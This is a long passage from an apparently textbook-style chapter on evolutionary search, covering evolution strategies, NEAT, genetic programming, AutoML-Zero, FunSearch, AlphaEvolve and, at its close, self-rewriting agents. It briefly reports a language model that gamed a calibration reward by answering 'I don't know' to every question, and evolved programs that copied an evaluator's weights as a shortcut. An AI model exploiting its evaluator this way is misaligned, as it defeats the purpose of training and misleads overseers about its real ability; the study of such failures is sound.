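It adds a small multiple of this estimate to θ and repeats. The estimate is a sum of the perturbations, each weighted by its score. Truncation selection discards poor candidates, but this method uses them too, because a low score indicates a direction to avoid.

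Take f(θ) = −(θ − 3)², with its peak at 3, and start from θ = 0 with σ = 0.5. Let the two perturbations be ε = +1 and ε = −1. They give the parameters 0.5 and −0.5, with scores −6.25 and −12.25. The estimate is

(1/(0.5 × 2)) × (−6.25 × 1 + −12.25 × −1) = 6.

The true gradient is also −2(0 − 3) = 6. Adding a tenth of it moves θ to 0.6, where the same two perturbations give an estimate of 4.8, which again equals the true gradient.

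The match is exact only because the perturbations are ±1. A pair ±e would give 6e², which is 24 for ±2 and 1.5 for ±0.5, and only the average over many pairs is 6. The pairing also matters. With ε = +1 alone, the estimate is −12.5, which points away from the peak, because every score here is negative and the formula multiplies the perturbation by the raw score. In a mirrored pair, the part common to both scores cancels. Salimans and colleagues always evaluated perturbations in such pairs, and they replaced the scores with ranks so that one extreme result could not dominate an update.

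### Scores with steps

The derivation differentiates the density of the noise, which is smooth whatever the shape of f, and never f itself. Suppose a system scores 1 if its single parameter is above 0 and 0 otherwise. At θ = −0.5 the slope of f is zero, so it gives a gradient method no direction in which to move θ. With σ = 0.5, however, about 16 per cent of the perturbed parameters land above 0 and score 1. The slope of J is therefore about 0.48, and following it moves θ towards the step. Salimans and colleagues describe J as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective.

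σ must be large enough for some perturbations to reach the step. With σ = 0.05, the step is ten standard deviations away, so practically no perturbation reaches it.

This property suits reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods handle non-differentiable rewards by adding randomness to the actions, while ES adds it to the parameters and then runs the perturbed network for a whole episode. Salimans and colleagues argue that this helps in long episodes, because the variance of a basic policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, and that of the ES estimate does not. In practice, policy-gradient methods reduce this variance by discounting later rewards or learning to predict them, which can bias the estimate.

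### The results of 2017 on control and games

Before 2017, many researchers doubted that evolution could optimize networks with more than about 10,000 parameters. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested ES on simulated robots and 51 Atari games. On the robot tasks, they compared how much simulated experience ES and TRPO, a well-tuned policy-gradient method, needed to reach the same final performance. ES needed 0.3 times as much as TRPO on a swimming task, but almost 8 times as much on a two-legged walking task. On Atari, an hour of ES on 720 processors beat the published results of a day's training with A3C, another gradient-based method, in 23 games and did worse in 28. ES used about three times as many game frames, but roughly the same amount of computation because it skipped backpropagation.

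The speed came from how the work divides among machines. If every machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so each machine only has to send a single score. Gradient methods, by contrast, have to exchange whole gradients. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

The success depended partly on how the networks were built. On some games, randomly perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so different perturbations gave the search much the same information. Salimans and colleagues had to add a form of normalisation to make the early networks more sensitive to small changes in the image. ES needs a genotype in which mutations produce varied behaviour, much as the circuit search needed one in which changing a symbol could change an output.

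### How closely ES follows the gradient

The estimate in the worked example equalled the true gradient, so ES might just be an inefficient way to compute gradients. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient there, so they could compare it with the ES estimate at every step. Their network had 3,274,634 weights, and each update used 10,000 perturbations with σ = 0.002.

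The correlation between the two averaged 3.9 per cent. Even so, after 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99 per cent of the test digits correctly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which trains on gradients from small batches of examples, reached 98.69 per cent.

Next, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the true gradient until its correlation with the original was as low as that of the ES estimate. Training with this noisy gradient produced almost exactly the same learning curve as ES, including the small fluctuations. This is strong evidence that ES with a small σ behaves like SGD with noise, at least on this task.

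The 3.9 per cent correlation is about what one would expect from geometry. With M mirrored pairs in d dimensions and a small σ, the expected correlation is roughly √(M/(M + d)), which gives 3.9 per cent if the 10,000 perturbations form 5,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also found that a correlation of 20 per cent takes about 274,000 perturbations, which is consistent with the formula. They used the noisy-gradient version to estimate that ES with a 20 per cent correlation would reach 98.99 per cent accuracy after 40,000 updates, close to SGD's 99.11 per cent.

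At a correlation of 3.9 per cent, the random part of each update is about 26 times as long as the useful part. Training still works because the useful parts accumulate over many updates while the random parts partly cancel. Many directions also hardly affect the score, so noise in them does little harm. Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which every input appears twice. The duplication doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder, and ES behaves exactly as before once the noise and learning rate are rescaled. The difficulty depends on how many directions affect the score, which can be far fewer than the number of parameters.

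Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ES is still not a sensible way to train a digit classifier, because backpropagation gets a better gradient from a single pass. They also warn that MNIST may not be representative of other problems with as many parameters.

### When the cloud matters more than its centre

Zhang and colleagues used a very small σ. With a larger σ, the difference between J and f starts to matter, because J is the average of f over the whole cloud. Suppose f has two bell-shaped peaks, one 10 high with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 6 high with a standard deviation of 1. With σ = 0.02, a cloud centred on the narrow peak averages 9.8, and one centred on the wide peak averages 6.0. With σ = 0.5, the averages are 2.0 and 5.4, so J is now higher at the lower peak.

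*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed this effect on artificial two-parameter landscapes. One was a hill with a small hole at the top where the score dropped to zero. With σ = 0.16, the centre of the cloud settled in the middle of the hole, since most of the perturbed points lay on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as a conventional gradient method did. On another landscape, the path to higher scores steadily narrowed, and the wide cloud got stuck early while the gradient method reached the end.

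On a third landscape, a flat stretch with a score of zero interrupted the slope. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed it because some perturbations landed on the far side and scored well. A gradient method could also cross if it had enough momentum, the tendency to keep moving in its previous direction. When Lehman and colleagues removed the high ground on the far side, the gradient method with momentum still moved into the zero-score area, because momentum carries a search forward regardless of what lies ahead. ES stayed where it was because its widely spread perturbations sampled the area ahead before it moved.

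They then looked for the same preference in networks of about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid walk. They trained ten networks with each of ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm until all walked about equally well, then added random noise to the weights. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. This is partly expected, because ES had trained with noise of exactly that size (σ = 0.02), while the genetic algorithm's mutations were only about a ninth as large. But the result does show that ES had found a different kind of solution from TRPO, which reached the same score by following gradients. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether tolerance of changed weights has other benefits, such as tolerance of unfamiliar surroundings.

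### How small the noise must be

ES looked like SGD at σ = 0.002 but not at σ = 0.02, and the experiments don't show where between these values the change happens. The boundary depends on the number of parameters d. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as d grows, the expected ES update converges to the ordinary gradient of f at θ. They call this linearisation, because only the local slope of the score still affects the update.

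The reason is that a perturbation in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d. If this length goes to zero, almost all perturbations land very close to θ. The theorem assumes that f is smooth within some fixed distance of θ, that its gradient there stays bounded as d grows, and that f does not grow too fast elsewhere. f can have jumps further away, since perturbations hardly ever reach them.

A small example shows what goes wrong with larger noise. Let

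f(x) = x₁(x₂² + x₃² + … + x_d²).

The true gradient at the origin is zero, but each of the squares averages σ² in a perturbed vector. These small contributions add up, so the expected ES update has a component of (d − 1)σ² along x₁. With a million parameters, this component is about 4 when σ = 0.002 and about 0.01 when σ = 0.0001. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the error for cubic functions generally grows in proportion to σ²d, except in special cases where it cancels. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as d grows, the error neither vanishes nor grows, and if σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit.

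By this measure, Zhang and colleagues used perturbations of length about 3.6, and Lehman and colleagues used perturbations of length about 8.2. The theorem describes a limit, so it does not give a cut-off for any particular network, and whether a length is large or small depends on the curvature of the score. The theorem also covers only the expected update, and a finite sample of perturbations still adds all the noise that Zhang and colleagues measured.

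So ES is a noisy gradient method when σ is small enough for the dimension, and otherwise it optimizes a different function. This limits how far its advantages can be combined, because when σ is small enough for ES to follow the gradient closely, the perturbations are too small to detect a step or cross a gap.

### An objective that spans two conversations

Even when ES approximates a gradient, it needs only scores, which can make an awkward objective easy to use. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model's claims about its own knowledge to match what it could answer. They asked the model a trivia question and then, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A correct answer with a "yes" scored 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" scored 0, and the other two combinations scored 1 each.

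The point for correctness stops the model from exploiting the evaluator. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match between claim and performance, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

ES can use this reward without special treatment. It perturbs the weights, the perturbed model takes part in both conversations, and the evaluator scores the pair. Ordinary backpropagation computes the error of one run at a time, and no differentiable path leads from the answer in one conversation to the claim in the other. A policy-gradient method can still treat both replies as actions and give them a joint reward, so Park and colleagues' conclusion that backpropagation cannot compute gradients across the two is too strong as a general claim. In their own comparison, two reinforcement-learning methods that use backpropagation, PPO and GRPO,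 both improved the model to some extent.

The d′ in the table compares how often the model claims to know an answer when it is right and when it is wrong. It converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. A value of 0 means the claims carry no information about whether the model is right, and Park and colleagues regard 1 as moderate.

| Training | d′, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | d′, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy |
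|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% |
| Supervised | 0.40 | 38.8% | not tested | not tested |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% |
| ES | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% |

According to the published rates, the smaller model's gain came from claiming less often to know the answers to questions it got wrong. It made this claim for about 50 per cent of those questions before ES and 23 per cent after. For questions it got right, the rate was about 58 per cent both before and after. The improvement carried over to three other question sets without further training.

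GRPO, the closest rival to ES, took about four times as long on the same hardware. In another test, the smaller model first learned a set of invented facts. ES then raised d′ on those facts from 0.20 to 0.65 with little loss of accuracy, while PPO and GRPO made the model forget nearly all of them. These comparisons depend on how well each method was set up, and GRPO did better than ES in one case, the 3-billion-parameter model on Korean questions. The results support ES as a practical choice for this objective, but they do not show that gradient-based methods cannot work for it.

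Park and colleagues also tested which weight changes mattered by applying only some of them to the smaller model. The largest 10 per cent raised d′ to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain, while the smallest 60 per cent had almost no effect. They suggest that a specialised part of the network may be responsible. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that much of the change ES makes to a large weight vector is harmless noise, as seen on MNIST.

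## Mutating structure: programs, network wiring and circuits

A system's structure is its parts and how they connect, such as the links between neurons or the operators in a formula. Its parameters are the numbers that fill a given structure, such as weights and constants. Evolution strategies change the parameters of a structure the designer has fixed, while other methods change the structure itself. Every mutation of the majority circuit was structural, because the circuit had no parameters to adjust.

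### Networks that work with one shared weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, tested how well networks can perform through structure alone. They evolved networks in which every link had the same weight, and ran each network with six values of that weight between −2 and 2. The networks could not rely on tuned weights, so they had to score well through their wiring and the functions their neurons computed. The table compares these networks with hand-designed ones on three simulated control tasks, where higher scores are better.

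| Task | Network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Separately tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Swinging up a pole | Hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Two-legged walking | Evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Two-legged walking | Hand-designed | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car racing | Evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
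| Car racing | Hand-designed | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The evolved networks balanced the pole, walked and drove when all their links shared one well-chosen weight, while the hand-designed networks did nothing useful without tuned weights. The evolved walker had 210 links, compared with 2,804 in the hand-designed one.

The evolved networks still failed when each link got its own random weight. Gaier and Ha think this is because the signs of the weights must agree. They had first tried to evolve networks that would work with separate random weights, which seemed to succeed for a while, but a bug had given every link the same value. The range of test values also mattered, since networks evolved with the weight fixed at 0.7 failed completely at 0.6.

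On MNIST, the best shared weight gave 91.9 per cent accuracy, about the same as a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights. Tuning each weight separately raised this to 94.2 per cent, but a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, reaches 99.3 per cent. Backpropagation tuned these networks poorly. CMA-ES and another method that uses only scores found better weights, perhaps because the evolved mixture of neuron functions provides little useful gradient information.

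Structure and parameters are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method that gives each link a fixed random weight and then searches for a subset of links that performs well. It never changes a weight, so in one sense it searches only for structure. But removing a link has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, so the method also chooses between zero and the random value for each weight. The structure it finds works only with the random weights used in the search.

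### Genetic programming on expression trees

Genetic programming usually stores a formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. The formula (x × x) + (2 × x) looks like this:

```
        +
      /   \
     ×     ×
    / \   / \
   x   x 2   x
```

Suppose the specification gives the outputs −1, 1, 5 and 11 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which fit x² + x − 1. The tree above returns 0, 3, 8 and 15, so its total error is 10. A second tree, (x − 1) × (x + 2), is off by 1 on every test, for a total of 4.

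Subtree mutation picks a random point in a tree and replaces everything below it with a new random subtree. For example, replacing x + 2 in the second tree with 3 × x raises the error from 4 to 10. Subtree crossover instead takes the replacement from another parent. Replacing the first tree's 2 × x with the second tree's x − 1 gives (x × x) + (x − 1), which is correct. The same subtree is less useful if it replaces the first x, because the result, ((x − 1) × x) + (2 × x), has an error of 4.

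Each tree has seven points, so there are 49 ways to move a piece of the second tree into the first, and only one of them produces the correct formula.

### Bloat

Evolving programs tend to keep growing even when their fitness has stopped improving, which is called bloat. Large programs take longer to run, are harder to read, and contain more useless code for mutations to change.

One proposed cause is that useless code protects the rest. Suppose the correct formula acquires an extra term, (x − x) × S, where S is a subtree with 37 points. The term is always zero, so the formula still works. The tree now has 49 points, and about three quarters of them lie inside S, where a mutation does no harm. The short version has no useless code, so mutation breaks more of its offspring. Over many generations, the padded version may leave more working descendants, although both have the same fitness.

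Another explanation is that many more long programs than short ones produce a given behaviour, so a search that drifts among equally good programs will usually drift towards longer ones. A third is that crossover leaves the average size unchanged but produces many very small trees, most of which are too simple to score well. Selection removes these, so the average size of the survivors goes up. All of these mechanisms could operate in the same run.

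The simplest remedy is to limit size or depth. Another is parsimony pressure, a penalty for size like the one Katz and Peled used, but it needs careful tuning. With a penalty of 3 per point in the example above, the single variable x would have a total of 15, from an error of 12 and a penalty of 3. It would beat the correct formula, which has no error but a penalty of 21.

Gaier and Ha ranked networks on both size and performance, so they did not have to decide how much performance to give up for a smaller network. One network clearly beat another only if it was no worse on either measure and better on at least one. In a fifth of cases they ignored size, because a useful change may need several additions before it improves performance. A designer can also bias the mutations, for instance by making deletions more likely than insertions, or remove redundant code after the run.

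### How NEAT grows a network

Evolving the structure of neural networks has two further difficulties. Crossover can easily scramble networks, and a new neuron or link usually lowers fitness until evolution has adjusted its weights. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) addressed both difficulties with a method called NEAT.

The crossover problem arises because a network's hidden neurons, those between inputs and outputs, can appear in any order without changing what the network computes. If one parent lists three neurons as A, B, C and another lists them as C, B, A, their child may get C, B, C and lose A. Three neurons have 6 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Networks with different wiring are even harder to match.

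NEAT proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with networks that have no hidden neurons, only links from inputs to outputs.
2. It mutates weights and occasionally structure. One structural mutation adds a link between two neurons. Another splits a link by switching it off and putting a new neuron in its place. The link into the new neuron gets a weight of 1 and the link out of it gets the old weight, which keeps the initial disturbance small.
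3. It gives every new link an innovation number, which all descendants inherit. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number.
4. In crossover, it lines up the parents' links by number. The child takes each matching link from either parent at random, and the unmatched links from the fitter parent.
5. It groups similar networks into species, whose members compete mainly with each other.

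In the table below, both parents descend from a network with links from inputs A and B to output O. A mutation in parent P split the link from A with a new neuron, H, and a mutation in parent Q added a link from a third input, C. P is the fitter parent.

| Innovation number | Link | Weight in P | Weight in Q | Weight in a possible child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to O | 0.6 (off) | 0.7 | 0.6 (off) |
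| 2 | B to O | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | A to H | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |
| 4 | H to O | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| 5 | C to O | none | 0.3 | none |

NEAT uses the numbers to match the links without analysing what either network does. It also uses them to measure how different two networks are. In a simple version, the distance is the number of unmatched links plus 0.4 times the average weight difference between matched links. P and Q have three unmatched links and an average difference of 0.7, so their distance is 3.28. If the designer sets the limit for a species at 3, P and Q belong to different species.

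NEAT protects new structures by making the members of a species share fitness. It divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, so a species gets offspring in proportion to its average fitness rather than its total. Suppose an established species has 20 members, each with a fitness of 10, and a new species has 4 members, each with a fitness of 8. Without sharing, fitness-proportionate selection would give the new species about 14 per cent of the offspring. With sharing, it gets about 44 per cent, which gives evolution time to tune the new networks' weights.

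Starting with small networks also saves effort, because each unnecessary link adds a weight that the search must tune. A population of random networks would begin with many links that had not been shown to improve performance.

Evolving structure was not obviously worth the effort. An earlier method, Cellular Encoding, evolved both wiring and weights to solve a hard version of pole balancing, in which a controller keeps poles upright on a moving cart. A rival method with fixed wiring then solved the same problem five times faster by restarting with a different number of hidden neurons whenever it got stuck. Stanley and Miikkulainen report that NEAT was five times faster than that, and that removing any one of its main components made it worse. This is good evidence for NEAT's design, but only on a task that needs tiny networks.

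### Direct and indirect encodings

NEAT uses a direct encoding, in which the genotype lists every neuron and link. An indirect encoding instead stores rules for building the system. Cellular Encoding, for example, stores a program of cell divisions that grows a network from a single cell. The program can reuse one instruction in many places, so the genotype can be much smaller than the network. Stanley and Miikkulainen chose a direct encoding for NEAT because an indirect one can bias the search in ways that are hard to predict.

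The best-known indirect encoding is the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which Picbreeder uses to generate images. A CPPN computes a value for each point in space, such as the colour of each pixel. The image version that Kumar and colleagues describe takes each pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs.

The neurons use a mixture of functions that produce regular patterns. A bell-shaped function of x gives the same value at −1 and 1, so anything computed from it alone is symmetrical. A sine function of x repeats at regular intervals. When NEAT adds a neuron after a symmetrical one, the result can also be symmetrical, so a face might change its expression and still have matching halves.

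A direct encoding of a 100 × 100 pixel greyscale image would need a genotype of 10,000 numbers, and a typical mutation would change one pixel. A mutation to a CPPN can widen both eyes of a face at once. The same CPPN can also draw the image at any resolution. However, irregular details are harder to encode in a CPPN, because changing a single pixel may take several extra neurons.

A CPPN can also describe another neural network. The designer gives each neuron a position in space, and the CPPN takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight of the link between them. A small genotype can set millions of weights this way, though only in patterns that the CPPN can express.

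### Harmful mutations, neutral mutations and evolvability

Structural changes are more likely to do harm when the parent is already good. In the tree example, the first tree had an error of 10 and the second had an error of 4. Of the 49 crossovers, 20 produce a child with a smaller error than the first tree and 19 produce one with a larger error. Only one child has a smaller error than the second tree, and 39 have a larger one. Once the formula is correct, no change can improve its score. Most parts of a working program also depend on each other, so a change near the top of a tree or early in a list of instructions can affect everything that uses its result.

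Neutral mutations, like the one in the majority run, offer a way around this. The formulas (x × x) + (x − 1) and (x × (x + 1)) − 1 compute the same function, but they have different neighbours. Changing the inner 1 of the second formula to 2 gives x² + 2x − 1, which no change of a single symbol in the first formula can produce. A population that spreads over many versions of the same function can therefore reach more new functions with a single mutation.

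A genotype's evolvability is its ability to produce useful new behaviour through mutation. Two formulas can have equal fitness but different evolvability, and ordinary selection can favour the more evolvable one only indirectly, through the success of its descendants. Evolvability also depends on the encoding. CPPNs make coordinated changes easy, and NEAT's rule for splitting a link makes a network more likely to survive the addition of a neuron.

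However, a search that allows neutral changes may spend much of its time evaluating programs that behave exactly like their parents, and code with no function may never acquire one. Stanley and Miikkulainen make this criticism of GNARL, an earlier system that added unconnected neurons so that evolution could connect them later.

### AutoML-Zero and the rediscovery of backpropagation

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) applied structural mutation to learning algorithms. Each candidate program had one part that set up its memory, one that made a prediction and one that learned from the correct answer. The instruction set had 65 operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Real and colleagues limited it to roughly what schools teach before calculus, so it contained no derivatives or ready-made machine-learning components.

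Working programs are rare in this space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard method, when the search was limited to the necessary operations and programs of the right length. Evolution was five times more efficient than random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

In the best-known experiment, the programs had to imitate small neural networks with random weights. When the evaluator used a single network, evolution copied that network's weights into the program. When it used many different networks, this shortcut no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation. However, Real and colleagues had limited the search to operations that occur in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent and had fixed the length of each part of the program,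 which left the search to find the right arrangement of those operations.

A later experiment removed most of these restrictions and started from empty programs. The task was to tell two classes of small images apart. In 13 of 20 runs, evolution found an algorithm that did better than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best one reached 84.06 per cent accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.22 per cent for the two-layer network and 77.65 per cent for a linear model. It used several known techniques that evolution had rediscovered, including normalised gradients and a form of weight averaging. Removing the averaging lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

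A run at this scale used 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, the run would cover roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs. To reach this speed, Real and colleagues tested programs on simplified images and abandoned poor performers early. They also detected programs that behaved alike and reused their scores, which made the search four times faster. They kept these duplicates in the population because later mutations might affect them differently. To limit the programs' growth, they made deleting an instruction twice as likely as adding one.

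The two-layer network was a weak baseline even in 2020, and the instruction set could not express convolution, which good image models of the time relied on. AutoML-Zero did not produce a better learning algorithm than people already had, so it is important mainly for showing that evolution can assemble one from simple parts.

### Symbolic regression today

Structural evolution is most competitive today in symbolic regression, where the result is a formula rather than a large network. The original version of SRBench, the standard benchmark, had 122 problems whose true formulas were unknown to the contestants. *Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026) still uses these problems, 62 of which are synthetic. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports critics' objection that SRBench's averaged results obscure important differences between methods.

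In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) responded with a smaller, more varied selection of 24 data sets. They ran 25 methods 30 times on each, with up to six hours for tuning and one hour for the final search. Sixteen of the methods evolve formulas. Five others rely wholly or partly on neural networks trained by gradient descent, including transformers that learned from many examples to write formulas.

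The evolutionary methods Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD were among the most accurate on the 12 general data sets, but no method was best on all of them. The comparison uses each method's best result from 30 runs, which is better than a typical run would give. It includes only methods that produce formulas, so it does not show that evolution would beat an ordinary neural network on the same data.

The other 12 data sets came from science, and on these, accuracy did not reliably show whether a method had found the right law. The usual measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. For Kepler's six planets, the formula closest to the accepted law had an R² of 1.00, but it used a hyperbolic tangent, a function that levels off. In the real law, a planet's period keeps growing with its distance from the Sun, so the formula would fail for more distant planets. Aldeia and colleagues credit only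 ITEA, an evolutionary method, with recovering a law from first principles. It found the relation between the brightness and period of certain variable stars, with an R² of 0.97.

*Transformer Semantic Genetic Programming for d-dimensional Symbolic Regression Problems* (2025) gives a more direct numerical comparison of methods, including standard genetic programming, deep symbolic regression (in which a network learns by policy gradient to write formulas), and a hybrid that uses a transformer to produce the offspring in genetic programming. The table shows the median error (lower is better) on four of the paper's 24 data sets.

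| Data set | Standard genetic programming | Deep symbolic regression | Hybrid with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman II 34 2 (physics formula) | 0.225 | 0.649 | 0.088 |
| Cloud | 0.410 | 0.465 | 0.284 |
| ESL | 0.532 | 0.469 | 0.357 |
| Apnea 2 | 0.685 | 0.942 | 0.930 |

Standard genetic programming beat the gradient-trained method on three of these four, and the hybrid beat both on three. But these comparisons use errors on the training data, so they measure how well each method fits the examples, not how well its formulas generalise.

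Outside symbolic regression, the recent evidence is thinner. *Methods in Exploration and Interpretability for Automating Discovery* (Wilson, 2025) describes programs evolved as graphs that are competitive with deep reinforcement learning on Atari games and standard robot tasks, and with leading neural networks at outlining structures in biomedical images. Wilson took part in this work, and the claims concern these particular tasks rather than neural networks in general.

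Aldeia and colleagues found that most of the top performers in symbolic regression use a separate numerical method, rather than evolution, to set the constants in each formula. GPZGD, for example, evolves the structure of a formula and fits its constants by stochastic gradient descent. Fitting the constants avoids a weakness of early genetic programming, which drew them at random and could discard a formula with the right structure because its constants were wrong.

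## Language models as the source of mutations

AutoML-Zero had to test trillions of programs because it mutated them at random, and nearly all of the changes were useless. A language model trained on code can read a program first and make an informed guess about what to change.

Random mutation samples a child program from a distribution p(child | parent) that the designer fixes in advance. A language model samples it from p(child | parent, other programs, their scores, the problem description), and training has shifted this distribution towards code that a person might write. Suppose a program sorts a list to find its largest element. A model can replace the sort with a single pass through the list, which means changing several lines at once because the new lines only work together. Random mutation would usually have to change them one at a time, and most of the intermediate programs would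 fail. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Evolution through Large Models, by Lehman and colleagues, as a system that used language models as mutation operators in this way.

The genotype is now ordinary source code, often with comments and meaningful names, so people can read the winning program too.

Using a language model to propose programs is expensive. In the experiments described below, the open-source system ShinkaEvolve cost about 2.5 to 4 cents per program, so a typical search can try only hundreds or thousands of candidates. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by asking for several different programs in one request. If the prompt costs *a* and each program costs *b*, five separate requests cost 5*a* + 5*b*, while one request for all five costs about *a* + 5*b*.

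The language model's guesses can also be bad. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) penalise replies that contain no edit, programs that fail to run, and copies of programs the search already has. They note that most edits bring no improvement once a program is close to the best known result.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves one function inside a fixed program. Its best-known application is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n.

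The fixed part of the program builds a cap set greedily. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. In two dimensions, even a constant priority is enough to reach the maximum size of four. With ties broken in counting order, the program accepts (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and rejects the other five vectors. In higher dimensions, the order matters much more.

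FunSearch divided its programs into separate populations called islands. To make a prompt, it drew two programs from one island, favouring high scores and short code. It listed the worse one as version 0 and the better one as version 1, then added the opening line of version 2 for the model to complete. The model could combine ideas from both programs, so one step could perform both mutation and crossover. The evaluator ran the new function, discarded it if it crashed, took too long or gave an invalid result, and otherwise scored it. From time to time, the system cleared the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

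Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from Codey, a fast code model. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before.

FunSearch also improved the lower bound on the capacity, which describes how fast cap sets grow with the dimension. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity is the least upper bound of cₙ^(1/n) over all n. The 512-point cap set in eight dimensions shows only that the capacity is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18. FunSearch raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184 by evolving a priority function for a related construction. This is still far below the best upper bound, 2.756.

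When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code, they noticed that the evolved function treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three and handled them very symmetrically. They used this symmetry to build larger constructions than the original search had reached. The pattern would have been much harder to see in a bare list of vectors.

### One iteration of AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's next system, which can change blocks of code larger than a single function. The user supplies a description of the problem, a working initial program and an evaluator. Writing these can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

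Wang and colleagues describe an iteration roughly as follows:

1. The system samples a parent from its database of earlier programs, together with some other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from the problem description, these programs, their scores and instructions on how to format an edit.
3. A language model from a small ensemble replies with some reasoning and one or more edits. Each edit gives a passage to find in the parent and the text to put in its place.
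4. The system applies the edits to produce a child, and the evaluator runs and scores it. This is often the slowest step, since one mathematical problem allows each program up to 1,000 seconds.
5. The child enters the database, which combines islands with a MAP-Elites grid. When the database is full, the system ranks the programs by measures such as score and diversity and deletes some.

In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, for example, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. The parents were versions of an expert-written routine, and the prompt described the algorithm, Google's TPU chips and some possible optimisations. One edit removed a conversion to 8-bit integers, which was unnecessary because the existing number format could represent the values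 from 0 to 255. The evaluator ran each child on a real chip. For this routine, it encrypted random inputs, checked the decrypted outputs and used the running time as the score. Removing the conversion cut the time from about 6.3 to 3.5 milliseconds.

Random mutation could also have deleted a conversion, but it would have been less likely to split a large array into two blocks and adjust the surrounding code, another of the successful edits. Within 24 hours on 100 chips, the search made the complete operation 2.5 times as fast. It also made two operations in another encryption scheme 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. A programmer reviewed the best code before merging it into the library.

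AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is an algorithm that, according to DAIR.AI's summary of *AlphaEvolve*, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve also raised the best known kissing number in 11 dimensions, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, from 592 to 593. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) later applied the system to 67 problems.

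DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, though Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* documents the system for users of the cloud service. Several groups have written open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### Evolving AI agents

The program being evolved can itself be an AI system. Such searches usually keep the language model's weights fixed and evolve its scaffold, the code that prompts the model, controls which tools it can use and combines its answers.

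*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite on coding tasks instead.

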